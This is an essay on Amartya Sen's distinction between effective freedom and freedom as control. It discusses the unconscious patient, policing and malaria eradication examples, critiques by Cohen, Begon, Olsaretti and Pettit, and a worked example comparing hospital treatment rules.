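# Effective freedom and freedom as control when AI decides as people would have chosen

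## Sen's claim that people can be free when others decide

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen uses the term "effective freedom" for getting what one would choose, whoever makes the decision. A person has what he calls "freedom as control" only if she makes the decision herself. The two usually go together. Someone who picks her own dinner, for example, makes the decision and gets what she picked. But when a doctor, a relative, a government or an AI system that estimates people's preferences makes the choice she would have made, she has effective freedom without control. Sen holds that she can be free even then. Philosophers and economists have argued over this since the early 1980s. Some think Sen has mistaken a different good for freedom. Others agree with him but disagree about what else must be true of the decider.

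### Functionings, capabilities and two aspects of freedom

The claim is part of Sen's larger project of finding the right measure of how well people's lives go and how fairly a society treats them. Economists commonly measure income or utility, meaning pleasure or satisfied desire. Sen looks at functionings, the things a person is or does. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1990, Sen gave adequate nourishment and good health as examples of elementary functionings, and achieving self-respect and taking part in community life as examples of more complex ones. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings she can choose from. Income is a poor guide to capability, because someone who spends much of a decent salary on kidney dialysis has less freedom than the salary suggests. Utility is also a poor guide, because people deprived for a long time learn to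 want little and to take pleasure in small mercies.

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, also defines capability formally. He describes a way of living as a vector with one entry for each functioning, and a person's capability as the set S of all the vectors within her reach. Standard consumer theory values such a set by its best member alone, so if v(x) is the value of living in way x, the value of S is the largest v(x) in S. Removing every option except the best would then leave the person no worse off. Sen rejects this because a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but the first could have eaten. He therefore writes x/S for "x, chosen from S" and counts it as a different achievement from x/T, the same x chosen from a smaller set.

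*Development as Freedom* (Sen 2000) treats both opportunity and process as parts of freedom. The opportunity aspect is what a person can get, and the process aspect is how she gets it, including who decided, whether anybody interfered, and whether the procedure was fair. In an example from his 1987 lecture, Sen might prefer *The Times* to every other newspaper, but choose a different paper or none at all if a government forbade people to read anything but *The Times*. The newspaper is the same in both cases, but the change in process has changed his preference.

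Sen's work on development depends heavily on the opportunity aspect of freedom. In 1984 South Africa had a national product of $2,340 a head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Sen credits much of the Sri Lankan figure to public provision of food and medical care. The government began distributing free or subsidised food in 1942, and the death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. Sen calls this a gain in the freedom to live long, although officials decided on the rations and the number of nurses, and hardly any of the people who lived longer took part in those decisions. Sen admits that life expectancy measures what people achieved and does not directly measure their freedom, but uses it because nearly everyone who has the option of a longer life takes it. That reason is a judgement about what people would choose. If freedom were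 only a matter of control, Sen could count the longer lives as a benefit people received, but not as a gain in their freedom.

### The liberal paradox and the meaning of "decisive"

Sen's explicit claim came out of a technical dispute in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking. His liberal paradox, published in 1970, shows that no rule can turn every possible set of individual preferences into a consistent and complete ranking of the alternatives while meeting two demands. The first, the Pareto principle, is that the rule must rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. The second is that at least two people must each be decisive over some choice in their own personal sphere, such as the colour of their walls.

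Sen's illustration, which Econlib retells, involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it would do Prude good, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so society must rank nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so society must rank those two outcomes the same way, which makes its ranking circular.

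Much of the argument that followed was about the word "decisive". In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) distinguishes a narrow reading, on which a person is decisive between A and B only if she can choose between them, from a broad one. On the broad reading, it is enough that her actual choice, or the choice she would have made if given the chance, determines which happens.

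Several critics held that liberty must be understood in the narrow sense. Robert Sugden's *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) lists Robert Nozick, Peter Bernholz, Peter Gärdenfors, Isaac Levi and Sugden himself as critics who thought Sen's theorem rested on a misleading picture of liberty. For Nozick, a right over one's own affairs is a right to fix certain features of the world, and it does not determine how society should rank the results. On this view, Prude's liberty consists in deciding for himself whether he reads the book. If the authorities know his tastes and confiscate the book before he can open it, he gets what he wanted but loses a liberty.

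One of Sen's two replies was that the theorem holds on either interpretation. In the example, if each man controls only whether he himself reads the book, Prude doesn't read it, Lewd does, and the result is b, which both like less than a. (A critic like Nozick can accept this, since on that view rights come first and collective rankings have to fit around them.) Pettit's own theory of freedom, which requires more than Sen's, doesn't avoid the problem either. Christian List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, shows that the theory is formally very close to Sen's liberal condition and leads to a version of the same paradox.

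The other reply was about liberty itself, and it has outlasted the dispute over the theorem. Sen (1982), in *Liberty as Control*, discussed the view that liberty is control over certain choices, and he returned to it a year later in "Liberty and Social Choice". Pettit quotes the second paper: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate". Sen did not deny that control is part of liberty. The social-choice account, as Sen describes it there, compares what happens with what the person would have chosen, whether or not that person makes the choice. Sugden replied in 1985 that this defence fails.

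### The unconscious patient

Sen's reply relies on a medical example, which Pettit reports from the 1983 paper. Doctors know that an unconscious patient would want to avoid a certain treatment. They think he is less likely to recover without it, but they respect his preference and withhold it. Sen judges that the doctors have served the patient's liberty well, and he calls this indirect liberty because the patient did not exercise it.

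Sen's argument needs the lower chance of recovery. If the patient would have wanted the treatment that was best for him, and the doctors gave it, Sen would say that they had served his liberty. A sceptic could reply that they had only looked after him properly, as they would have done for anyone, and that the talk of liberty adds nothing. That reply isn't available in Sen's version, because the doctors withhold treatment that would be better for the patient's health, so if they have done right by him in some way, it is not by making him healthier.

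Health is not necessarily the same as welfare, though. Some economists define a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences, and they could say that the doctors did serve the patient's welfare, because he cared more about something else than about recovering. Sen's example does not refute them, because it separates freedom from welfare only for someone who already thinks that a person's welfare is different from getting what she prefers. Sen does think this, and his argument about deprived people who have learned to want little gives a separate reason for it.

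Sen kept the idea over the following decade but changed his terms. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, he looks at people from the perspectives of their well-being and their agency (the goals they have, whether or not those goals do them any good), and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. The patient's refusal is a good example of agency at the expense of well-being. Sen also replaces "indirect liberty" with "power" in these lectures. A person has power when results come out as she would choose, and control when she herself operates the mechanism that produces them. In chapter 4 of *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he renames power "effective freedom". His later distinction between opportunity and process is slightly different, because process covers more than who decides. For example, a person may make every decision herself under a procedure that is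 unfair to her.

By 1992 Sen also had a practical reason for wanting a second notion of freedom besides control. Jessica Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, quotes his remark that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to give each person "all the levers of control over her own life". In a modern society other people run the hospitals, the water supply and the courts. A theory that recognised only control would have to treat nearly everything they do as irrelevant to freedom, whether or not they considered people's wishes.

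### Police on the street

Sen's policing example is about this ordinary sort of dependence. Police officers prevent crime in a street, and a woman who doesn't want to be mugged walks there without being mugged. The police control whether that happens and she doesn't. She may never find out that a patrol scared somebody off. But she would have chosen not to be mugged if it had been up to her, so Sen concludes that the police have served her freedom.

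Part of Sen's claim is easy to accept for a reason that has little to do with counterfactual choice, meaning what a person would have chosen if the choice had been hers. Sen's address in The New York Review of Books compares two people who cannot walk in a park, one because of a disability and the other because thugs would beat him up. Both lack positive freedom, the ability to take the walk. Only the second suffers a violation of negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others. Police who deal with the thugs remove an interference, and most people who think of liberty as being left alone would say that this serves liberty, without asking what anyone would have chosen.

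The policing case is also weaker than the hospital case in another way. Not being mugged is both good for the woman and what she wants, so the example does not separate her freedom from her welfare. The officers have never heard of her and do not act on her preference. They assume that nearly everyone wants a safe street, or they simply enforce the law, and they would patrol the same way if she were the one resident who enjoyed the danger. The doctors, in contrast, withhold a treatment because this patient would have refused it.

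Both cases have the same parts, however, and so do the harder ones that Sen's critics raise.

| | Unconscious patient | Street policing |
|---|---|---|
| Person and preference | A patient who would refuse a treatment | A woman who does not want to be mugged |
| Options | Give the treatment or withhold it | A street with muggers or without |
| Decider | The doctors | The police |
| Link from preference to decision | The doctors know of the refusal and act on it | The police assume a wish that nearly everyone has, or just enforce the law |
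| Outcome | No treatment, and a lower chance of recovery | No mugging |

By "preference", Pettit means a disposition to choose that the person has now, even if she has no occasion to use it. The disposition has to be a present one because following a counterfactual choice gives the actual person power only if that choice expresses something about her as she is. If the doctors followed the choice of an idealised patient with better values and more medical knowledge, they might make a wiser decision, but it would be hard to describe it as the actual patient's.

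### The argument and its disputed premises

Sen's reasoning from the hospital case can be put in five steps.

1. The patient is unconscious, so he has no control over his treatment, whether the doctors follow his preference or override it.
2. If they follow it, they serve his liberty. If they override it, they do not.
3. Their following it is no better for his welfare, and by their own estimate it is worse for his recovery.
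4. So something that belongs to liberty can vary while control stays the same and welfare points the other way. Liberty is more than control.
5. What varies is whether the decision goes as the patient would have chosen. So a person can be free, in this respect, when others decide, provided that they decide as she would have chosen.

Whether the first premise is true depends on how the doctors know what the patient would have chosen. If he wrote down his refusal last year, he exercised control earlier, and a defender of freedom as control can say that the doctors are carrying out his decision. Pettit mentions past instructions as one of several ways in which a preference can guide other people. The clearest case for Sen is one in which the patient never decided anything and the doctors work out what he would have said, though this is also the case in which they are most likely to get it wrong.

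Sen and critics who tie freedom to control disagree about the second premise. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Begon quotes, identified real freedom with "the circumstance of genuine control over one's life". Cohen separated two values in the successful exercise of freedom: that the world conforms to my will, and that I bring this about. Someone with this view can accept that the doctors helped the patient, because his will prevailed, and still deny that they made him free. Executors who carry out a dead man's will also respect his wishes, but nobody calls him free on that account. Sen's best answer is that the patient is alive and the matter is his own body, so if the doctors had forced the treatment on him, it would be natural to complain that they had violated his liberty. If overriding his wishes violates his liberty, it is odd to say that respecting them has nothing to do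 with liberty. This seems right, but it shows only that respect for his liberty required the doctors to hold back, not that he was free.

Even people who accept the fourth step disagree about the fifth. Pettit defends Sen's broad conception, but requires that the person get what she prefers because she prefers it. He would add that this must hold whatever she happens to prefer, and without depending on anyone's continuing goodwill. Begon defends freedom as control but still accepts the hospital case. She counts a person as in control when her preference determines the outcome, even if someone else acts on it, so "control" in Begon's sense includes cases that Sen's does not. She denies that people are free when the world merely happens to go their way, and she reads Sen's effective freedom as counting them as free in such cases.

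The patient meets her standard and Pettit's, but it is doubtful that the woman on the street does, because the doctors respond to his refusal and no officer responds to her. The hospital case is good evidence that liberty involves more than control, but much weaker evidence for the wider claim in the fifth step. Sen needs that claim to argue that the police, or the officials who fed Sri Lanka, serve people's freedom as well as their interests.

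## Malaria eradication as freedom without control

Malaria is another of Sen's examples of effective freedom. A government drains the pools where mosquitoes breed, sprays houses and treats the sick until the disease stops spreading. The residents would have chosen to live without malaria, although none of them actually made that choice. Sen concludes that they have gained a freedom, "freedom from malaria", as well as better health.

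The officials who run a malaria eradication campaign look at infection rates, budgets and medical advice. They may have to answer to voters, but they do not ask each resident, and they often have aims of their own. Sen's 1987 lecture gives a similar example from England and Wales. Life expectancy there rose by six or seven years in each decade that contained a world war, but by only one to four years in the other decades between 1901 and 1960. Sen attributes the difference to the planned distribution of food and medical care, which the wartime governments organised because they were anxious to keep the population fit. People got the longer lives they would have chosen, but what they would have chosen was not the governments' reason for acting.

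Hardly anyone wants malaria, but some residents might not have chosen the campaign. A woman might object to strangers spraying her house, or think the money should go to irrigation. Doctors can withhold a treatment from one patient and give it to the next, but a government cannot leave the mosquitoes around one house and remove them from the rest of the village. If this woman changed her mind, the campaign would not change. Its result matches what nearly everyone prefers, but it does not track any single person's preference, because tracking requires that the outcome would have been different if that person had preferred something else. At most, it tracks the preference of the population as a whole, if the officials would have stopped had most people objected.

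The number of people whose preferences the campaign matches also depends on which choice we imagine them making. Almost everyone would choose to end malaria if nothing else were at stake. But a real government has to choose between a malaria campaign and other uses of the same money, and people disagree about that choice. The example is appealing partly because it leaves out the cost.

Eradication does not remove all individual choice. Begon points out that people in a malarial area can protect themselves with drugs and mosquito nets, and people in a malaria-free area can travel to a place that has the disease. Poor people often cannot afford to do either, so whether they fall ill depends largely on their environment.

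### Sri Lanka in the 1940s

In the 1940s, when Sri Lanka began distributing food, its government also greatly expanded the medical system, partly to tackle malaria. Sen gives these figures, counting doctors, nurses and assistant practitioners together as medical staff.

| Year | Free or subsidised food | Medical staff per million people | Deaths per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | No | 258 | 25.5 |
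| 1940 | No | 271 | 20.6 |
| 1950 | Yes | 357 | 12.6 |
| 1960 | Yes | 557 | 8.6 |

Sen used these figures against two economists, Bhalla and Glewwe, who had compared countries from 1960 onwards and found nothing exceptional about Sri Lanka. Sen replied that they had started too late, because the big changes in public provision and the big fall in deaths came in the 1940s. The death rate fell fastest in that decade, by eight per thousand. But it had already fallen by about five per thousand in the 1930s, before the food scheme and with hardly any more medical staff, so part of the later fall might have happened anyway. The figures also cover deaths from every cause, and the food, the extra staff and the malaria work all came in the same decade, so nobody can work out from them how many people survived because of the malaria work alone.

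Even an exact count of those survivors would be evidence about their freedom only if we assume, as Sen does, that nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. He adds in a footnote that people always have the option of dying sooner, but not always of surviving a fatal illness. On this view, a measure that keeps people alive gives them an option without taking away the opposite one. This seems right about length of life, but it does not apply to malaria itself, because people in a malaria-free country have lost the option of catching it there. The death rate also does not measure control, since it would have fallen just as far if officials had imposed the clinics as if residents had demanded them.

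### Cohen's dilemma

Cohen argued that cases like malaria put Sen in a dilemma, both in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*, and in an essay published the year before. If people are free whenever the world is as they would like it to be, then freedom from malaria is a freedom, but so is any piece of luck, and the word no longer has much to do with choosing. If people are free only when they secure an outcome themselves, the word keeps its usual meaning, but Sen, who also uses freedom to measure how well off people are, would have to ignore every benefit they receive passively. Cohen called this second view "athletic".

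Cohen argued that people get some benefits without doing anything to achieve them. A baby gets nourishment and health from what its parents give it. Adults get nourishment from a hospital drip, and health from sunlight or from living where there is no malaria. These benefits are more than pleasure, so a theory of utility misses them, and nobody gets them by exercising a capability. Cohen agreed with Sen that the right measure of advantage lies between the goods people own and the utility they get from them. He thought "capability" was too narrow a name for this measure, and proposed "midfare" for everything that goods do for people, with or without their participation.

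When someone exercises freedom successfully, Cohen found value both in the world conforming to their will and in their having brought that about. Eradication gives the residents only the first value. Cohen added that the second sometimes does not matter much, and malaria is a good example. A villager who no longer gets fevers has little reason to mind that he did not kill the mosquitoes himself. So Cohen could welcome eradication as much as Sen did, but he objected to counting the first value alone as freedom.

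Suppose that a drought kills the mosquitoes. The villagers are as healthy as they would be after a successful campaign, and they again have what they would have chosen. If Sen says that the drought has made them equally free, it is hard to see what his claim has to do with other people deciding on their behalf, since in this case nobody decided anything. He seems prepared to say it. Begon quotes a later remark of his that a person's freedom is enhanced when something he values occurs, even if he "had nothing to do with the occurrence". (Pettit's way out is to require that people get the outcome because they prefer it.)

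### Sen's reply

Sen answered in 1993 that he had never intended any athleticism, and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He wrote that active choice is an important part of living freely, but that freedom has many aspects and it is a mistake to think of achievements only in terms of one's own active choices.

This deals with the athletic half of the dilemma. If Sen never held that people benefit only from what they achieve themselves, his theory can count the baby's nourishment and the villager's health. But it counts them by using "freedom" in the wide sense, which is the other half of the dilemma. Sen says little to make that sense more natural, and Begon finds it as counterintuitive as Cohen did.

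The remaining disagreement might look like a dispute about a word, similar to one Sen discussed in his 1987 lecture. The economist Frank Knight had said that a man who cannot afford something lacks power, and that calling this a loss of freedom misuses the word. Sen thought the label might not matter as long as people gave the power itself its proper weight. He also thought that "freedom" appeals to people partly because they believe a free person is actually able to do things, and that it is unfair to rely on this appeal while defining the word more narrowly. A critic could object in the same way that "freedom" also appeals to people partly because they think a free person decides things for herself, and that Sen relies on this appeal when he applies the word to people who decided nothing.

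Whether eradicating malaria is called a gain in freedom matters for policy. If Sen is right, a government that does it without consulting anyone can say it has made people freer. On Cohen's view, the government can say it has made people healthier, but they may still complain that it ignored their freedom.

### Olsaretti on endorsement

Sen's theory could also escape the dilemma if freedom mattered for some reason other than that people must achieve things themselves. Olsaretti (2005), in *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*, finds such a reason in the idea that a functioning makes a person's life better only if she endorses it. Someone who is active in her community because she would suffer for staying at home is unlikely to benefit much from it. People are more likely to endorse how they live when they have chosen it freely, and being able to refuse helps them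 choose freely. A government therefore has reason to give people capabilities, and not simply to push them into the right functionings.

This argument does not require people to produce their own benefits. A resident who is glad to live without malaria endorses her situation, whoever brought it about. Olsaretti thinks it would be implausible to insist that people should control whether there is malaria in their environment.

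Begon objects that this makes endorsement too easy. Olsaretti requires only that the functioning is not forced on the person, and Begon thinks brainwashing, indoctrination or hypnosis could meet that requirement while bypassing the person's will. Olsaretti's argument also makes freedom valuable only as a means to endorsement. If a government had a better way to make people endorse valuable functionings, it would no longer have a reason to let them choose. Olsaretti considered a similar objection and replied that we do not know enough to identify when force would lead to endorsement in the long run. Begon is right that our ignorance is poor protection for freedom, because it would disappear if governments learned more.

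Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, discusses a related problem. Suppose a man at a family gathering believes he could leave, but his relatives have locked the doors. He is not free to go, but this doesn't spoil his evening because he doesn't know it. If endorsement is what matters, believing one is free seems as good as being free. Intropi replies that people usually know which options they have, and that a liberal state should not deceive them about those options. The second part of this reply seems correct, but endorsement cannot justify the rule against deception, because the deceived man endorses his evening as much as anyone. Freedom therefore needs some protection that Olsaretti's argument does not provide.

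Intropi's main question is closer to the malaria case than Olsaretti's is. Olsaretti is concerned with force, which leaves the other option open but makes it unacceptable. Intropi's example is a flight attendant who exercises because the airline would take her off flights if she gained weight. She could stop exercising and lose her job, but after eradication people cannot catch malaria at home whatever they do. Intropi argues that closing off an option can also damage people's endorsement of the one that remains. If a state made it impossible to smoke, some people would find smoking more attractive, and a person whose relatives lock her in every Christmas may come to despise the gatherings. So there is a reason to leave people free to do things that are bad for them.

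But both Olsaretti and Intropi recognise that basic biological functionings may be an exception. Most people would be just as glad to be alive and well fed if they had no alternative. Being free of malaria is surely another such functioning, since hardly anybody would value her health less because she could no longer catch the disease. Endorsement therefore gives a government almost no reason to preserve the option of catching malaria. This suits Olsaretti, who wanted to avoid an athletic theory, but it doesn't help Sen to show that eradication is itself a gain in freedom. Olsaretti's argument works best for areas such as religion and family life, where people's attitude to what they do often depends on whether they could have done something else.

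Intropi also draws on Olsaretti's argument to claim that outsiders have more reason to think a person endorses what she does if she could have done otherwise. People in a malaria-free district have no such alternative, so their freedom from the disease is no evidence that any of them wanted the government to eradicate it. Officials who want to know whether they did will have to find out another way, such as by asking them.

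### Begon on group control

Begon thinks they are obliged to ask. Since she ties freedom to control, she accepts more of Cohen's criticism than Sen or Olsaretti does. She avoids the athletic half of the dilemma by distinguishing what makes a life go well from what a just government should aim to provide. A person can be better off in a malaria-free environment they did nothing to bring about. But in Begon's view a just government should give people control over their lives, because this respects them as agents who can set their own goals and avoids paternalism. By paternalism she means interfering with people's choices because you distrust their judgement about their own interests and think yours is better.

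Individual residents cannot each control whether their district has malaria, because if one person's preference settled the matter, nobody else would have any control. Begon therefore gives control to the group that the policy affects, through a democratic process that counts everyone's preference equally. She compares eradicating malaria with sterilisation. A person may choose to be sterilised, giving up the option of having children for the sake of other options, but a government may not impose this. Similarly, a population may choose to rid itself of malaria, but the government should not eradicate it unilaterally.

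Begon holds that the group needs this control even when the benefit is secure. She imagines a ruler who sets up a health service and then hands it to a body he cannot influence, so that access to treatment no longer depends on his favour. But the people had no say in whether there would be a health service, so Begon thinks they lack freedom in an important sense.

Malaria is an easy case for a vote because almost everyone would support eradication. Other changes to a shared environment take away things that some people value. For example, a new industrial area may bring badly needed jobs but destroy a landscape that some residents love. To protect minorities, Begon proposes that the group making a decision should consist of the people affected by it, that it should decide only where a policy necessarily affects a group, and that individuals should keep room to control the central parts of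 their own lives. She would let a majority impose a vaccine with no side effects if it worked only when most people had it, but probably not one that made half the recipients infertile.

A malaria campaign meets these conditions fairly well, though it also decides for people not yet born, who cannot be consulted. Begon accepts some loss of control for future generations as a necessary evil.

A more serious difficulty is that one vote in a large electorate has almost no effect. Begon answers that control is meant to ensure that the government respects people, even if they do not get what they want. Losing a fair vote is not a paternalistic insult, but a government that acts on its own view of what is good for the majority, without taking account of anyone's decisions, insults everybody, including those who would have voted for the policy. This may be a good argument for democracy, but it changes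 what "control" means. Begon requires that a person's preference determine the outcome when a decision affects that person alone, but only that each member's preference have equal weight when it affects a group. The woman who did not want strangers to spray her house may have lost a fair vote, but she did not control what happened to her house.

A government that eradicates a disease without asking people also probably does not always insult them. Officials may spray a whole district because mosquitoes carry malaria from house to house and no household can stop this alone. They need not think anyone is a bad judge of their own interests. Begon argues similarly that curing cancer would remove an option from future generations, but that a government paying for cancer research to benefit people alive now is not being paternalistic, because it does not distrust anyone's judgement. The same defence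 seems to apply to malaria eradication. Residents could still complain that they should have had a vote, but they would need a reason other than paternalism.

A group can also have more control but less effective freedom, as Sen's comparison of India and China suggests. India had no famine between independence in 1947 and his lecture forty years later. Sen attributes this partly to newspapers and opposition parties, which made it hard for a government to ignore open starvation. In China, where the state controlled the press, a famine in 1958–61 killed between 16 and 30 million people. But China also distributed food and health care much more widely than India did, and by 1984 its life expectancy was 69 years, against 56 in India. With China's death rate, India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981. So although Indians had more control over their government, in ordinary years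 the Chinese had more effective freedom to live a long life. Begon can accept this, since she does not defend group control as a way of keeping people alive. But many people may die early under a policy that puts control first.

### Removing an obstacle

Someone who thinks that freedom requires control can still value eradication for the sake of freedom. Begon denies that freedom from malaria is itself a capability, but she treats it as a means to capabilities. Removing an obstacle gives people new options and can make them better able to choose among those they already had. For example, a person who no longer fears starvation can leave a job she hates, and a well-nourished person can think more clearly about what to do. A farmer who would have spent weeks in bed with malaria can use that time to work, travel or study.

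In Sen's formal terms, eradication adds many ways of living to the set within the farmer's reach and removes those that include malaria. Most capability theorists would see no real loss in this, because having malaria is not on their lists of valuable functionings. Begon also considers, and favours, the more demanding view that people should control every aspect of their health. On that view the farmer has lost something, even if he didn't want it, and this is part of the reason for letting the group decide.

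Cohen and Begon can agree with Sen that eradication enlarges people's choices in this way. But the drought would have enlarged them just as much, and so would an equally effective campaign that the residents had opposed. Removing an obstacle can therefore increase people's freedom to make later choices, whatever they would have chosen beforehand and even if nobody exercised freedom in removing it. To show that the residents were also free in the removal itself, Sen would need to connect their preferences more closely to what the government did.

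## When a decision follows a preference and when it only matches it

Pettit says that a person has a decisive preference when she gets what she prefers because she prefers it, "and not for any other reason". Getting what she prefers is not enough, even if she gets it every time. A woman who likes rain and lives in a wet town nearly always has the weather she prefers, but the weather matches her preference without tracking it, because the town would be just as wet if she preferred sunshine.

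The drought that kills the mosquitoes fails Pettit's test for the same reason. Cohen had accused Sen of ignoring this distinction. Pettit says he will not try to defend Sen against that charge, and instead describes a version of Sen's view to which the charge does not apply.

A decider also has to follow the preference that fits the situation. Someone might refuse a blood transfusion if the matter concerned only himself, but accept it if his children begged him to. Doctors who followed his general dislike of transfusions even then would get his preference wrong. In Pettit's account, a preference is decisive if, in each possible situation, what the person prefers for that situation determines what happens. So a person's preference can be decisive even when she wants to give way to other people.

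### Content independence

A preference between A and B is decisive only if the person would get A if she preferred A, and B if she preferred B. This is content independence, and Pettit takes his main argument for it from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Suppose a man in prison would rather be outside. If freedom required only that he get what he actually prefers, he could free himself by learning to like prison, although the walls and guards would be unchanged. With content independence he remains unfree, because he would still be inside if he preferred to leave. Pettit accepts that in ordinary speech we might say the contented man stays in prison freely, but he thinks the man's power to get what he wants is too limited, and depends too much on luck, to count as freedom.

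Economists who try to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer face the same problem. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. One ranking, by Puppe and Xu, compares two sets by pooling their options and counting how many of the best options in the pool each set contains. Bob's old set is {doctor, farmer} and his new one is {farmer}. Under his original preferences, being a doctor is the best option in the pool, so the old set scores 1 and the new set scores 0. After he adapts, being a farmer is the best option and both sets score 1, so the ban no longer seems to have reduced his freedom.

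Some economists respond by ranking the sets according to the preferences Bob could reasonably have, but they disagree about which preferences are reasonable. Costella argues that Bob's own preferences are enough if we use them to ask whether an option helps him express what he cares about. A man who takes up farming when he could have practised medicine shows much more of what he cares about than a man who had no alternative. Content independence is a simpler way to conclude that Bob has lost freedom, since he would not become a doctor now even if he wanted to. But it treats every pair of options alike, so it does not show how much freedom he has lost, as the rankings are meant to do.

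Content independence can also leave people worse off, because some people who can refuse food, shelter or medical care will do so, even when they would be better off if forced to accept it. Pettit finds forcing people appalling, but he expects critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson to say that the option to refuse is a luxury when it leaves people less healthy. For this reason he puts more weight on permission independence, the condition that a person's preference should not need anyone's continued goodwill to take effect. The critics can add that providing people with something usually leaves them able to refuse it. A person with plenty of food can still fast, and a person with a hospital nearby can stay at home. Malaria eradication does not leave this option open, so for each resident it fails the test of content independence.

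### Ways to hold a decider to a preference

Pettit describes several arrangements under which other people's decisions would follow a person's preference. Suppose a woman goes abroad and leaves her brother to manage her money. He might follow her letters or the instructions she left. He might guess what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss him if he guesses badly. Or he might invest to suit their sister, who has the same tastes, while the woman allows this only because it gets her what she wants. The sister is then her proxy, whether or not the brother knows it.

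The brother who fears dismissal may not care at all about his sister's wishes. For Pettit this does not matter, so long as a change in her wishes would change what he does. It is more troubling if a brother cares a great deal about what she wants but relies on a fixed idea of her that nothing she wrote could change. His motive would be better, but his decisions would not follow her preference.

Pettit treats the proxy as one case of virtual control. A person has virtual control when she leaves an arrangement alone because it gives her what she prefers, but would step in if it stopped doing so. Her preference does not guide what happens from day to day. Pettit developed the idea in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), where he presents the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of Sen's distinction between direct and indirect freedom. Someone who compares breakfast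 cereals and picks one has direct and active control. If she takes the usual box out of habit, but would notice and put back the wrong one, her control is direct but virtual. When a friend does the shopping, her control is indirect. It is active if she writes the list, and virtual if she lets the friend choose but would complain about a bad choice.

It is less clear that virtual control meets Pettit's own demand that a person get what she prefers because she prefers it. If the friend buys the right cereal because it was on special offer, the offer explains the purchase. The woman's preference explains only why the friend would not go on buying a cereal she disliked. In Pettit's work on institutions, as summarised in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021), rules explain why people keep up a regular pattern of behaviour, and self-interest explains why the pattern is resilient.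 A preference in virtual control likewise makes a good arrangement resilient without producing each good result.

That may be enough for shopping, where one wrong box does little harm and the woman can speak up before the next trip, but not for a one-time decision that cannot be undone. Virtual control also requires the person to notice when something has gone wrong and be able to act. The unconscious patient can do neither, so his doctors need some other connection to his preference, such as his past instructions or a relative who knows him well.

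### Whose preference the police follow

Pettit thinks Sen's policing example does illustrate a decisive preference, on two assumptions. The first is that citizens generally share the woman's wish not to be mugged and would openly admit to it. The second is that the police prevent crime because citizens share that wish. If the police then stopped serving her wish, they would be failing citizens generally, who would force them to change.

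He describes three ways this sort of pressure can act on a government, all of which could apply to a police force. Officials may fear how the public will react, for instance at an election. Campaigners may argue for people who do nothing themselves, as the consumer movement does for ordinary shoppers. Or the rules may expose officials to the effects of their decisions, as they would if senior officers had to live in the districts they policed. The last two count only if the people concerned accept the arrangement because it serves their preferences.

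All this shows what would happen if the police changed. To find out whether they track the woman's preference, we have to imagine that her preference changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose she comes to want fewer patrols because she is tired of officers stopping her son, while her neighbours are content. The patrols would continue. If most of the neighbours came to agree with her, the police might well cut the patrols, so the district's preference may be decisive even though hers is not. Pettit seems to accept this, writing that in such cases people have something close to indirect freedom "only at a very modest level and in a collective form".

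Her power therefore depends on how many people agree with her. When most do, she gets what she wants and the police act because people want it, whereas a drought or a lucky coincidence would give her only the outcome. But if she falls into the minority, she has no more influence over the patrols than the prisoner has over his door. This is easy to miss in Sen's example because almost everyone wants to avoid being mugged.

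### A hundred patients

The difference between following a group's preferences and following a person's is easy to miss when a decider is usually right. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who cannot currently speak for themselves. Ninety of them want a certain treatment and ten would refuse it. The hospital could use any of three rules.

Under Rule 1, the hospital treats everyone, which matches the preferences of 90 patients. Under Rule 2, it predicts each patient's preference from what they have said or written in the past, and is right for 80% of those who want the treatment and 80% of those who refuse it. It therefore treats 72 of the 90 willing patients and leaves 8 of the 10 unwilling ones untreated, for a total of 80 matches. Under Rule 3, the hospital goes by age. It treats the 80 young patients, 78 of whom want the treatment, and does not treat the 20 old ones, 8 of whom refuse it,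 for a total of 86 matches.

If we counted only matches, Rule 1 would rank first, even though the hospital ignores everyone's preferences under that rule. A better measure is group responsiveness, which is the chance of treatment among patients who want it minus the chance among those who refuse it. Rule 1 scores 1 − 1 = 0, Rule 2 scores 72/90 − 2/10 = 0.60, and Rule 3 scores 78/90 − 2/10, or about 0.67.

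Rule 3 does better than Rule 2 on both measures, even though no patient's treatment under Rule 3 would change if only that patient's preference changed. The hospital decides by age, so it does not treat an old man who wants the treatment, and it treats a young woman even if she refuses. Rule 3 scores 0.67 because old patients refuse more often than young ones and the hospital treats old patients less often.

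Rule 3 is defensible. The hospital could raise its matches from 86 to 90 by treating the old patients too, but it would then treat eight people against their will to treat twelve who are willing. If it thinks forcing treatment on someone is more than one and a half times as bad as leaving a willing patient untreated, it does better not to treat the old patients. A hospital that reasons this way takes preferences seriously, and might revise the rule if a survey showed that the young had turned against the treatment. It could then track the preferences of the young as a group, much as the police may track those of a district.

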